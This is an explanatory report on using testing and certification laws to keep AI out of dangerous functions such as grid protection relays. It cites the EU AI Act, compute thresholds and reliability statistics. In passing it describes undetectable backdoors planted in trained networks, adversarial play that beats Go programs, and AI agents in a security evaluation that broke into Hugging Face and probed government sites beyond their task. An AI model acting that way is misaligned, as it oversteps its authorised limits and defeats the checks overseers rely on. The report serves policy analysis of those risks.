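# Testing and certification mandates as a means of containing high-risk AI systems

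## What a testing and certification mandate is meant to contain

A testing and certification mandate is a law that allows only software that has passed a stated test to control functions that can kill people or do grave damage. Aviation, nuclear power and medicines already follow the general principle, which Russell (2023) described to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*: the provider must show that a product meets specified safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants to apply this principle to artificial intelligence, including AI too complex for engineers to check as they would check an autopilot.

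One example is the protection relay, a small computer in an electricity substation. It measures the current and voltage on a line, and when the readings indicate a fault such as a short circuit, it signals a circuit breaker to cut the line off. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from one of Poland's national computer-security response teams, lists such relays among the devices that protect a substation from electrical damage. A transformer can burn if a relay fails to trip the breaker. A relay can also trip it without cause, which cuts off supply, and if many do so at once a region can lose power.

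Under a mandate, the relay would run only software that had passed a stated test, say a fixed set of simulated faults with a time limit for each. A short program that compares readings with thresholds can pass, and an engineer can read all of it. A large neural network might do better on average and still not qualify, because nobody can show how it would respond to readings that the test left out. The mandate would keep the network out of the relay, but its owner could still sell it or use it to help write the next relay program, provided that program passes the test too.

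The mandate is meant to contain an AI system by limiting what it can act on, to keep it from causing grave harm whatever its aims or errors. This approach rests on the premise, stated in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. If that is right, a regulator can usefully control the points at which an AI could act without settling what it is trying to do.

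### Basic terms

Several of the terms sound interchangeable and are not.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the relay |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running software on chosen inputs and comparing the result with the right one | A laboratory feeds the relay a simulated short circuit and times the trip |
| Verification | Checking that a product meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must do or must never do | Engineers confirm that the relay always trips within the specified time |
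| Validation | Checking that a product which meets its specification also serves its real purpose | Engineers confirm that a trip within that time does save the transformer |
| Certification | A formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a stated standard | The body issues a certificate for one version of the relay software |
| Conformity assessment | The EU's term for the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before sale | The manufacturer completes the required procedure before offering the relay in the EU |
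| Mandate | A legal duty to pass a test or hold a certificate before sale or use | A grid operator that installs an uncertified relay breaks the law |

A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, solar farms feed weaker currents into a fault than conventional generators do. If the specification's writers considered only conventional generators, a relay could meet every requirement and still fail to detect a fault near a solar farm.

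Software is testable if engineers can show, by testing or proof, that its behaviour in its intended use stays within stated limits. The threshold program is testable in this sense. Much of the dispute is about whether any large neural network is testable for a given job.

### How the proposal differs from a ban and from voluntary testing

A ban on capable AI would apply much earlier, in the laboratory. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox proposed research review boards like those that vet medical experiments. A board would judge whether a project was narrow AI, such as mail sorting, or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at roughly human ability or above. Projects that might lead to AGI would face anything from supervision or funding limits to a complete ban. A relay mandate would not apply to the same project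 until someone tried to install the result in a substation.

In a 2023 statement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, asked the US Congress for two separate measures. The first was the means to impose an immediate pause on the development of AI more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The second was a licence for deploying powerful systems, which developers would obtain by proving those systems safe. A person can consistently support either measure and oppose the other.

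The institute's licence applies to the AI system, though, while the relay rule applies to the job. This is an advantage of the relay rule because, as Russell conceded to the senators, nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only those systems that threaten human survival. The relay rule doesn't need such a criterion, but it does need a list of jobs and a test for each, both of which are hard to produce.

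Voluntary testing may use the same tests as a mandate, but there is no consequence for skipping them. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law and still carry no penalty for organisations that ignore it. In the commitments they announced in July 2023, for example, major AI companies listed several kinds of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems but promised only to "give significant attention" to them, according to Russell.

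Both voluntary and mandatory schemes are in use. Prabhakar and colleagues, whose survey runs to August 2026, found no comprehensive federal AI statute in the United States, where the main federal risk-management framework remains voluntary. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on high-risk systems, although the EU has since revised the schedule for several of them. Under a voluntary scheme, a grid operator who found the certified relay too expensive could buy an uncertified one.

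### Why opaque models make the idea attractive

Russell told the senators that for most of the history of AI, engineers broke a task into parts, understood each part and assembled a system whose behaviour they could largely predict. In deep learning, they instead train a deep neural network, which is in effect a circuit with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters. Training makes quintillions or more of small adjustments to improve the network's performance on a large body of data. The result is a black box in the sense that engineers can examine everything inside it but find it largely impossible to understand.

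A reviewer can point to the line that sets the trip threshold in the relay's hand-written program, but a trained network has no such line. Even with a printout of every parameter, the reviewer would learn very little about when the breaker will open.

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025), in *When code isn't law*, argue that governments should keep the expert-agency model of oversight that has worked in aviation and nuclear power, but adapt it for AI. They say deep-learning systems don't fit the model as earlier technologies did, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than design and nobody can directly analyse them, specify them or audit them against regulations. They want policymakers to contain the risks of today's opaque models while supporting research into AI designs that developers can prove safe. The likely ingredients, according to the summary in the Center for Human-Compatible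 AI's *When Code Isn't Law* (2024), are a consolidated authority, licensing, compulsory disclosures about training data and modelling, formal verification of system behaviour, and the capacity to intervene rapidly.

Formal verification, which is also on that list, means a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Requiring it of systems that nobody can specify makes sense if the requirement works as a gate. An opaque model fails to qualify and stays out of the dangerous function, so its developer has a reason to build something that can qualify. Russell openly accepted this consequence in 2023, saying "so be it" if a provider cannot show that a system meets the criteria. He expected such rules to push developers to research how to make AI predictable and controllable.

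That expectation is plausible but rests mostly on analogy. Tegmark and Omohundro point to the clinical trials and safety research that drug companies fund because they need regulatory approval. An AI company could instead lobby for an easier test or sell its opaque model for uses the rule does not cover.

Researchers also disagree about how permanent the opacity is. Tegmark and Omohundro think many have given up too early. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute, to recover the useful knowledge inside such networks, so that AI tools could rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. They still doubt that the programs finally used in dangerous places will be neural networks. On their account, the mandate would let society use what the opaque model has discovered without ever giving the model control.

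### From safety engineering to AI safety writing

The idea draws on two older bodies of work, systems safety and proof-carrying code, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge both. They take systems safety from Nancy Leveson's textbook *Engineering a Safer World*. In their summary, a designer models the adversary's capabilities, the nature of the potential harm and the surrounding system that makes the harm possible. The computer scientist George Necula set out proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a mathematical proof that running it will satisfy certain rules, and the receiving computer can check the proof before running the program. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but checking it takes little. The receiver therefore does not need to trust the sender, which makes the technique interesting when the sender is an AI.

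Yampolskiy and Fox, expanding a 2011 conference paper, called for a field they named "AI Safety Engineering". Ideally, they wrote, every generation of a self-improving AI would produce a verifiable proof of its safety for outsiders to examine. They had little faith in external constraints, because an AI much more intelligent than people could probably get around any rule people imposed on it. They regarded sealed hardware as a stopgap and thought lasting safety had to come from the AI's own goals.

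In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann assumed instead that knowledge of how to build AGI would spread and that some people would release such systems. After that, the only limits on those systems would be the enforcement mechanisms of the other systems they met, and these mechanisms are only as secure as the computers they run on. They therefore recommended securing the infrastructure, and called better-secured software for the power grid by far the most urgent of their recommendations.

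Tegmark and Omohundro propose the strongest version of the mandate. They want critical infrastructure to run on hardware that will not execute code without a proof of compliance. In their example, a terrorist group tries to use AI to design a virus and spread it by drone. The data-centre chips would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesis machine would not fill an order without a safety proof, and the drones would not fly. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories come first on their list, followed by the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. ARIA, a British research funding agency, later took up a related idea in its gatekeeper programme.

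Tegmark and Omohundro answer the worry that a superior intelligence will outwit any constraint by arguing that no degree of intelligence allows a system to prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible. This is a good answer for the proof checker, because even an AI that could talk a human guard into opening a door could not get the checker to accept an invalid proof. But the proof concerns a formal description of the relay. The physical relay in the substation also has passwords, network ports and a maintenance crew, which an attacker could target instead.

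### Three conditions for containment

A mandate contains an AI system only if it meets three conditions. It must cover every function through which grave harm could occur. Its tests must be valid, meaning that passing them shows that a system is safe enough in real use. It must also be enforced, so that no uncertified system gains control of a covered function.

An attack in Poland on 29 December 2025 provides evidence on coverage and enforcement. Intruders struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat-and-power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska found that the intruders' infrastructure overlapped heavily with that of a known hacking group. The case therefore shows the condition of the equipment an AI would encounter, but gives little evidence of what an AI would do.

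A mandate can miss serious risks if it covers too little of the system. Even if every relay in the country ran certified software, engineers would still load the trip thresholds separately, as settings. If no rule covers the AI tool that calculates those settings, the certified software will carry out any bad instruction the tool produces. The attackers in Poland disabled other equipment at the substations, the remote terminal units that carry readings and commands between a site and the grid operator. The operator lost remote control of the stations, though the farms kept producing electricity. A rule that covered only relays would not have applied to those units.

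The attack on a second heat-and-power plant in the same campaign is more troubling for anyone who has to list covered functions. The intruders began at a wind farm and crossed into the plant's network, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. They crossed through a private APN (a closed mobile-data network for a company's remote equipment), a route that CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes as previously unobserved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* reports that they forced a steam turbine and a water treatment system to shut down. Someone listing a power plant's dangerous functions would probably not have thought of a wind farm's mobile connection. An AI also doesn't need a machine to act through. Russell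 noted that AI systems can already send email, buy services such as DNA synthesis and hire people, and a person can open a circuit breaker by hand.

Test validity can fail even when the list is complete. Russell's research group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would have caused a human opponent no difficulty. A certifier who tested those programs in ordinary matches against champions would have passed them. Similarly, a trained relay could trip correctly on every fault in the test set but fail on a pattern of readings that nobody had recorded, or that an attacker had designed to make it fail. Russell also cited work showing that an outside company hired to train a network can plant an undetectable backdoor in it, so that a specially prepared input produces whatever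 output the company wants. A laboratory acting in good faith would certify a relay with such a backdoor, and the certificate would give grid operators a reason to install it widely.

Enforcement failed in Poland on this kind of device. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers used default credentials to enter remote terminal units made by Hitachi Energy and uploaded malicious firmware, the built-in software that runs the device. The units had a security feature meant to block such uploads, but nobody had switched it on, and a known flaw would have let unsigned firmware through anyway. The attackers also got into Hitachi's protection and control relays through a default file-transfer account that the manufacturer recommends disabling. Certifying the original software does not protect a device once an intruder can replace that software.

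Default passwords are easy to change, and after the attack US agencies urged operators everywhere to change them, since the weakness is not limited to particular vendors, Manufacturing Business Technology reported. Fixing the underlying insecurity takes longer. Peterson and colleagues argue that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s, but that an ecosystem worth trillions of dollars has already been built on insecure ones. They compare the problem to earthquake codes, which require owners to reinforce old buildings as they renovate instead of demolishing them all at once. A relay mandate phased in this way would leave older relays, some without a reliable check on what they run, in service long after the law took effect.

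## Deciding which functions and which software the rule covers

A lawmaker can apply a mandate to certain functions or to certain AI models. If a mandate listed tripping a circuit breaker as a function, anyone who wanted software to control a breaker would need a certificate for that software. A mandate on models would cover AI above some size or level of ability, whatever its owners use it for. The EU's AI Act covers both functions and models, while California, New York and Illinois have recently passed laws that cover models.

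The AI Act's list of functions comes closer to a mandate than the rules for models do, because a provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling a system with a listed function. The rules for models mostly require developers to evaluate, document and report, and no authority has to certify a model before release.

### The EU's list of functions

Under the AI Act, an AI system with a listed function is "high-risk". Article 6 gives two ways a system can become high-risk, according to the marked-up copy of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

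One way the EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk is through existing product law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on products such as lifts, toys, pressure equipment and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires a third-party conformity assessment.

The other way is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, from biometrics and school admissions to border control and elections. Critical infrastructure is the most important area for containment. It covers AI systems that providers intend as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned relay in a substation would fall under electricity, since none of the Annex I product laws deals specifically with substation equipment.

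A provider of a high-risk system must test it before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, though often no outside body is involved.

The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and carry at least as much risk as the uses already there. Software that decides which orders a DNA synthesis company will fill does not fit easily into any of the eight. Adding a new area would require the European Parliament and the member states' governments to amend the Act, which is slow for a list that must be updated as AI changes.

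### What counts as a safety component

Whether the rule covers software used in infrastructure depends almost entirely on the definition of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, rewrote that definition. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property.

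The legislators said they worried that the old definition was unclear and might cover more systems than the risk justified. They added that the provider determines the intended purpose, and that a system used solely for the non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. However, such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

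An AI system that schedules power stations to save fuel is on the list if a bad schedule could black out a hospital, even though its purpose is optimisation. The clause that puts it there mentions health and safety but not property, so it is less clear whether the list includes a scheduler whose worst failure would burn out equipment without hurting anyone.

Misuse is a bigger gap, because the definition is based on what happens when a component fails or malfunctions. An attacker could take over a remote-control system and use it to disconnect a town without the system malfunctioning. The Act requires providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, but only once their system is high-risk. A mandate aimed at containment would have to account for misuse earlier, when deciding what to cover.

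The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, published in May 2026, before the amendment, take a narrow view of which AI systems in critical infrastructure are covered. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, the draft covers such a system only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It excludes systems that merely inform or optimise, and those intended exclusively for cybersecurity. On that reading, an AI system that carried commands between a substation and the grid operator would probably be excluded, although the attackers in Poland disabled that kind of equipment in December 2025.

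William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* describes the Commission as resisting pressure to interpret the high-risk category broadly. There is a reasonable case for this restraint, because a list that covered every program in a power company would make the relay hard to pick out among thousands of harmless tools. But the draft classifies systems by their intended purpose, while containment depends on what someone could do with them.

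### An exemption that providers apply to themselves

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a use listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

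The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before sale, register the system, and give the assessment to a national authority on request, but it doesn't need approval. Since the July amendment, the register entry gives the condition the provider relies on but no longer a short summary of the grounds. This change, which the European Union presented as simplification, leaves officials with less information in the register when they decide which assessments to request.

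The exemption is hard to claim for a relay, because it is hard to argue that a device whose failure can burn a transformer or cut off a region poses no significant risk. A provider of infrastructure software can avoid the rule more easily, by concluding that its product is not a safety component. On that view, the product falls outside Annex III, and the provider has no duty to write an assessment or register. An authority would have to find the product by some other means before it could disagree.

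### New dates, and equipment already on the market

None of the European Union's requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The amendment moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The EU said it delayed the requirements because technical standards, national authorities and assessment arrangements were late. It could not prepare tests and testers on time for its existing list of functions, which is a reason for caution about lengthening the list.

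Systems already on the market get a further concession. For example, a manufacturer that lawfully sells the first unit of a learned relay in November 2027 can keep selling identical units after the deadline without additional certification, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. Only systems intended for use by public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. The concession spares manufacturers from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to rush a model to market before the deadline and to avoid redesigning it afterwards, even if the redesign would make the relay safer.

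### Machines with self-evolving safety functions

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, whether software triggers mandatory certification depends on both its function and its technique. If software with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function in a machine, the design must undergo EU type-examination, in which a notified body examines and certifies it. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type testing of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives the example of a camera that detects people in the work zone around a robot.

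This is close to the relay rule, but the regulation's key term, "self-evolving", has no official definition. A narrow reading would cover only software that keeps learning while the machine is in use, and would exclude a network that the manufacturer trained and then froze. The Danish Technological Institute uses a broader working definition that includes any machine-learning software that operates on generalisations from data, whether it is trained before or during use. The institute sells these examinations, so it benefits commercially from the broad definition. That definition is still better for safety. The institute says the rule exists because of features such as opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both.

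The July amendment also stopped most of the AI Act's requirements from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars, trains and aircraft already had a similar arrangement, in which each sector's own rules contain the AI requirements.

### Weapons and the decision to launch

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore requires no assessment of military software that releases a weapon, although this is one of the most dangerous functions software can perform. Any requirement to assess such software has to come from national law or a treaty.

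The US National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025 made it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision states a policy but sets no test for the software around the decision. Unlike a certificate, a launch rule of this kind reserves the job for people, so no AI can qualify for it however well it performs. Reserving the job for people is easier to defend than setting any pass mark, because one error could kill millions.

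### Listing models by computing power and revenue

Lawmakers have used the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model as a rough measure of how powerful it is. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that the model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

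Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack, but they do not have to show that a model is fit for any particular job.

The three American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Illinois, whose governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, follows California in placing heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, Illinois will require these developers to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Only a few models exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

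Counting operations is attractive because a developer knows the figure before anyone has to agree on what the model can do. Its weakness is that compute is, as Aguirre writes in *How to not build AGI*, "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, so Aguirre expects that a limit would have to be lowered over time or might stop being useful.

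Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model's own training may take few operations even though much of its ability comes from the large one. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) would therefore count the operations used to train the large model towards the small model's total.

A $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties is a sensible way to protect small firms from paperwork, since revenue indicates which firms can afford an audit. But it is a poor way to find the riskiest system, because revenue has very little to do with danger. A start-up with a powerful model and few customers would stay below the threshold and avoid those duties.

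### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre, who is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, proposes to sort AI by three properties, each of which a system has in a strong or weak form:

- **Autonomy** is strong if the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight. A system also counts if someone could easily make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots are examples.
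- **Generality** is strong if the system has a wide scope, performs tasks nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not.
- **Intelligence** is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold qualifies here and GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties determines the tier. A system with none is in RT-0 and faces no requirements. A system with one is in RT-1, where requirements depend on risk and use. They may include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A system with two is in RT-2. Its developer must register the training, and national authorities must approve a safety case and independent audits before deployment.

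A system with all three is in RT-3. Its developer must get a safety and security plan approved before training begins, and must guarantee before deployment that the risk of major harm stays within authorised limits. Any model that takes more than 10^27 operations to train, or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, is in RT-4 and is forbidden until governments agree to lift the cap.

The tiers are based on the view that the most acute risks come from the three properties in combination. A chess program is superhuman but can only play chess. A system would need all three properties to understand a power grid, plan an attack on it and carry out the plan. The tiers track this danger better than a count of operations does, but they replace a number with three judgements that a developer can dispute.

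### Four systems on one grid

Suppose a grid operator uses four AI systems. A small neural network decides when a protection relay trips, and a coding agent writes the relay's firmware. Engineers in the control room consult a chatbot during faults, and office staff use a general chat model for letters and reports.

| System | EU function list | Model thresholds (10^25 in the EU, 10^26 in three states) | Aguirre's tier |
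|---|---|---|---|
| Learned grid relay | Caught | Not caught | Between RT-0 and RT-2 |
| Control-room chatbot | Disputed | Underlying model caught if large enough | RT-2, if it can only give advice |
| Coding agent | Not caught | Underlying model caught if large enough | RT-3, or RT-2 if it can only write code |
| General chat model | Not caught | Caught if large enough | RT-1 to RT-3, depending on its ability |

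The relay is the clearest case for a list of functions. Its purpose is to prevent damage in the electricity supply. It has to run on a small computer inside a substation, so its training would take far fewer than 10^25 operations. In Aguirre's scheme it is narrow, and its tier depends on whether it matches an expert engineer and whether opening a breaker counts as a complex action. A mediocre relay network could land in RT-0 and face no requirements, because the scheme counts weak performance as weak intelligence. A capability list alone is therefore a bad way to protect a substation.

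The chatbot is harder to classify, and a court could decide either way on whether it is a safety component. Its provider would call it user assistance, and the draft guidelines exclude systems that merely inform. But an engineer with two minutes to isolate a fault may just follow the chatbot's advice, and if wrong advice could endanger people, the clause on failure ought to apply. The exemption for preparatory work would not help the provider much, because according to Cuatrecasas, the draft does not treat a system that produces a specific recommendation as preparatory.

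The coding agent never interacts with the grid. If it writes an ordinary program that compares readings with thresholds, that program probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act. The Act's function list would then cover neither the agent nor the program. The relay mandate would cover the program, because it applies to any software in the relay, regardless of who or what wrote it.

The general chat model isn't on any function list, yet it may be the most capable of the four. A threshold would bring it under the model rules, but its developer would not learn from them whether an engineer should give it access to a breaker. Neither approach can replace the other, because the relay is dangerous due to its position despite being small, while any danger from the chat model comes from what it can do from anywhere.

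### Grave harm without a listed function

This last point is the most serious objection to containing AI by function. A capable system could damage a substation without being officially deployed there, by breaking in or persuading an employee, or it could attack something that nobody thought to list.

An incident in July 2026 gives the objection some support. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

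No list of covered functions would have stopped this. Nobody had appointed the agents to run anything at Hugging Face, so there was no function to certify. The AI Act also exempts testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release, so if the agents ran on an unreleased model, the EU's model rules might not have applied either.

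The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government sites during the summer. Probing a site is much less serious than breaking into a company, but in both cases the agents were dealing with outside systems that no one had entrusted to them.

These incidents show that agents can gain access to systems outside their assigned task, and that a developer may fail to prevent it. They are weaker evidence that agents could cause grave harm, since breaking into a software host is much less serious than setting an electrical transformer on fire. The Hugging Face agents were also taking part in a test of hacking ability, so their behaviour may not indicate how an AI system assigned to write letters would act. Even so, a regulator cannot safely assume that an AI will stay within the job its owner gave it, because some agents have already gone outside theirs.

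### What narrow coverage still protects

Defenders of a function list can reply that its purpose is to keep machines that can kill people within tested limits even when an AI or a person breaks into the network, not to stop every intrusion. An intruder who takes over a power company's office computers can read its email and corrupt its accounts. But if the company's relays run certified software that the intruder cannot replace, they will still trip when the current exceeds their limit. The same applies to a reactor's shutdown system or the pressure valve on a chemical tank.

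This reply is persuasive for functions with a clear physical boundary and a short description. The list should also be short, because every added function needs its own specification, its own test and people who can run it, and the EU's delays suggest that these are scarce. Tegmark and Omohundro put nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories at the top of their list because a regulator that can protect only a few things properly should begin with those where one failure would be worst.

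However, this protection depends on how well the rule defines the function. An entry for "relay software" would be weaker than one that describes the effect to be controlled, such as "anything that can open or hold closed a transmission breaker". The second entry would cover the relay's settings and update channel as well as its program, whether or not a provider calls them safety components.

Even a well-written list of dangerous functions leaves out harm that builds up from many small parts. No regulator would demand a certificate for the software in a thermostat, but a few million thermostats switching on together could overload the same grid that the certified relays protect, and the relays would respond correctly by cutting off supply. Other harms don't involve a listed machine at all, as when an AI helps someone design a pathogen. The Illinois law instead defines catastrophic risk by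 its outcome, including the death or injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. That definition covers harm by any route, but it leaves testers with no particular machine to examine and no obvious point at which to stop.

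## Setting the pass mark and counting the tests it takes

Once lawmakers have listed a dangerous function, they need to say how well software must perform it. Testing cannot show that a program never fails, so the pass mark has to be a failure rate above zero. Choosing that rate is a political decision about how much harm the public will accept. The rate also determines how many tests a developer must run, and the strictest rates require too many to be practical.

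Suppose a country has 10,000 protection relays, and each meets one real fault a year. If each relay may fail to trip once in 1,000 faults, the country should expect about ten failures a year, or about one if the limit is once in 10,000. Engineers can calculate these figures, but they can't say whether ten burnt transformers a year are acceptable.

The relay needs a second pass mark because it can also trip without cause. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) use a household fuse to explain the difference between on-demand and continuous functions. Breaking the circuit during an overload is an on-demand function, which engineers measure in failures per demand. Carrying current the rest of the time is a continuous function, which they measure in failures per hour.

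### How engineering standards match rigour to harm

IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). The more risk a safety function has to remove, the higher its level and the lower the failure rate it must achieve. An on-demand function must fail less than once in 10 demands at SIL 1 and less than once in 10,000 at SIL 4. A continuous function must fail less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4.

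Software takes on the level of the function it serves. If the developer cannot show that the safety-related part is separate from the rest of the program, the whole program takes on that level. A neural network would probably count as a single part, because nobody can identify which of its parameters trip the breaker.

However, the standard recommends or "highly recommends" particular development methods, and does not require the developer to show that the software itself achieves the failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood think this demonstration should be routine, but know of very few cases in which a developer has given assessors an adequate one.

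Aviation has a similar arrangement. A function such as flight control, whose failure could destroy an aircraft, may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software, assigns software to one of five levels according to the worst result of a failure, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures that have no effect on safety.

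At level A, the developer must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The tests must exercise every statement and every decision in the program, and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Level B requires tests of statements and decisions but not of individual conditions, level C requires only tests of every statement, and level D doesn't specify how much of the code the tests must exercise. At the higher levels, people who did not write the software must do much of the checking.

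None of this yields a failure rate. The committee behind the previous version, DO-178B, looked for a way to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification. Littlewood (2000) recounts in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the committee concluded no available method gave trustworthy enough results, so it set no numerical target for software. This is partly why the standard relies on process.

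DO-178 has a very good safety record. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, write that no commercial aircraft crash on record stems from a failure of software certified under it. Their source for this dates from 2011, before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software that worked as specified pushed the nose down.

It is also hard to say how much of the record is due to the process. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary for extremely reliable software but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. There is little data on how reliable the software from any particular process is. Even good data would describe the average product, but a certifier has to judge a specific one.

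Process evidence is much weaker still for a neural network. Tests that run every statement in a hand-written relay program exercise every rule the programmer wrote. But in a typical network, a single input runs almost every statement, because the code mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, and the behaviour depends on the numbers being multiplied. The developer of a learned relay therefore has to rely on test results far more than aviation developers ever have.

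### How many failure-free tests a claim needs

Let p be the probability that the software fails a test. If the tests are independent of each other, it passes a single test with probability 1 − p and passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A bad system can therefore pass by luck. The regulator chooses the largest chance of this that it will tolerate, called a, and requires enough tests that a system with failure rate p would have only that chance of passing them all:

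(1 − p)^n = a

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≈ −ln(a) / p

For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and −ln(a) is about 3, so the developer needs about 3/p tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6/p. Confidence of 95% means that a system with a failure rate of p or higher would pass at most 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the system is safe.

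A pass mark of 10^-3 takes about 3,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence, 10^-6 takes 3 million and 10^-9 takes 3 billion. If each test is an hour of operation, 3 billion tests take about 342,000 years. Meeting the 10^-9 mark at 99% confidence takes about 525,000 years.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply the same calculation to the limits in IEC 61508:

| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
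|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-1 | 30 | 10^-5 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-2 | 300 | 10^-6 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 10^-3 | 3,000 | 10^-7 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 10^-4 | 30,000 | 10^-8 | 300 million |

These numbers make it practical to test whether the relay trips when it should. At SIL 3, a laboratory that simulates one fault a second could finish in 50 minutes. Showing that the relay avoids false trips at the same level would take 30 million hours of operation. A grid operator could accumulate those hours in about four months by connecting 10,000 of the new relays to live lines without letting them control the breakers.

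The calculation assumes that the system never fails a test. If it does fail and the developer repairs the fault, Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat the repaired system as a new program and restart the count from zero, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault. The regulator could instead decide in advance to allow one failure, but the developer would then need to run about 4.7/p tests for 95% confidence.

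### Why the strictest marks are out of reach

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how badly testing falls short of aviation's needs. They took a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. At that rate, one copy of a system would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the wait to 114,155 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because the systems are so expensive.

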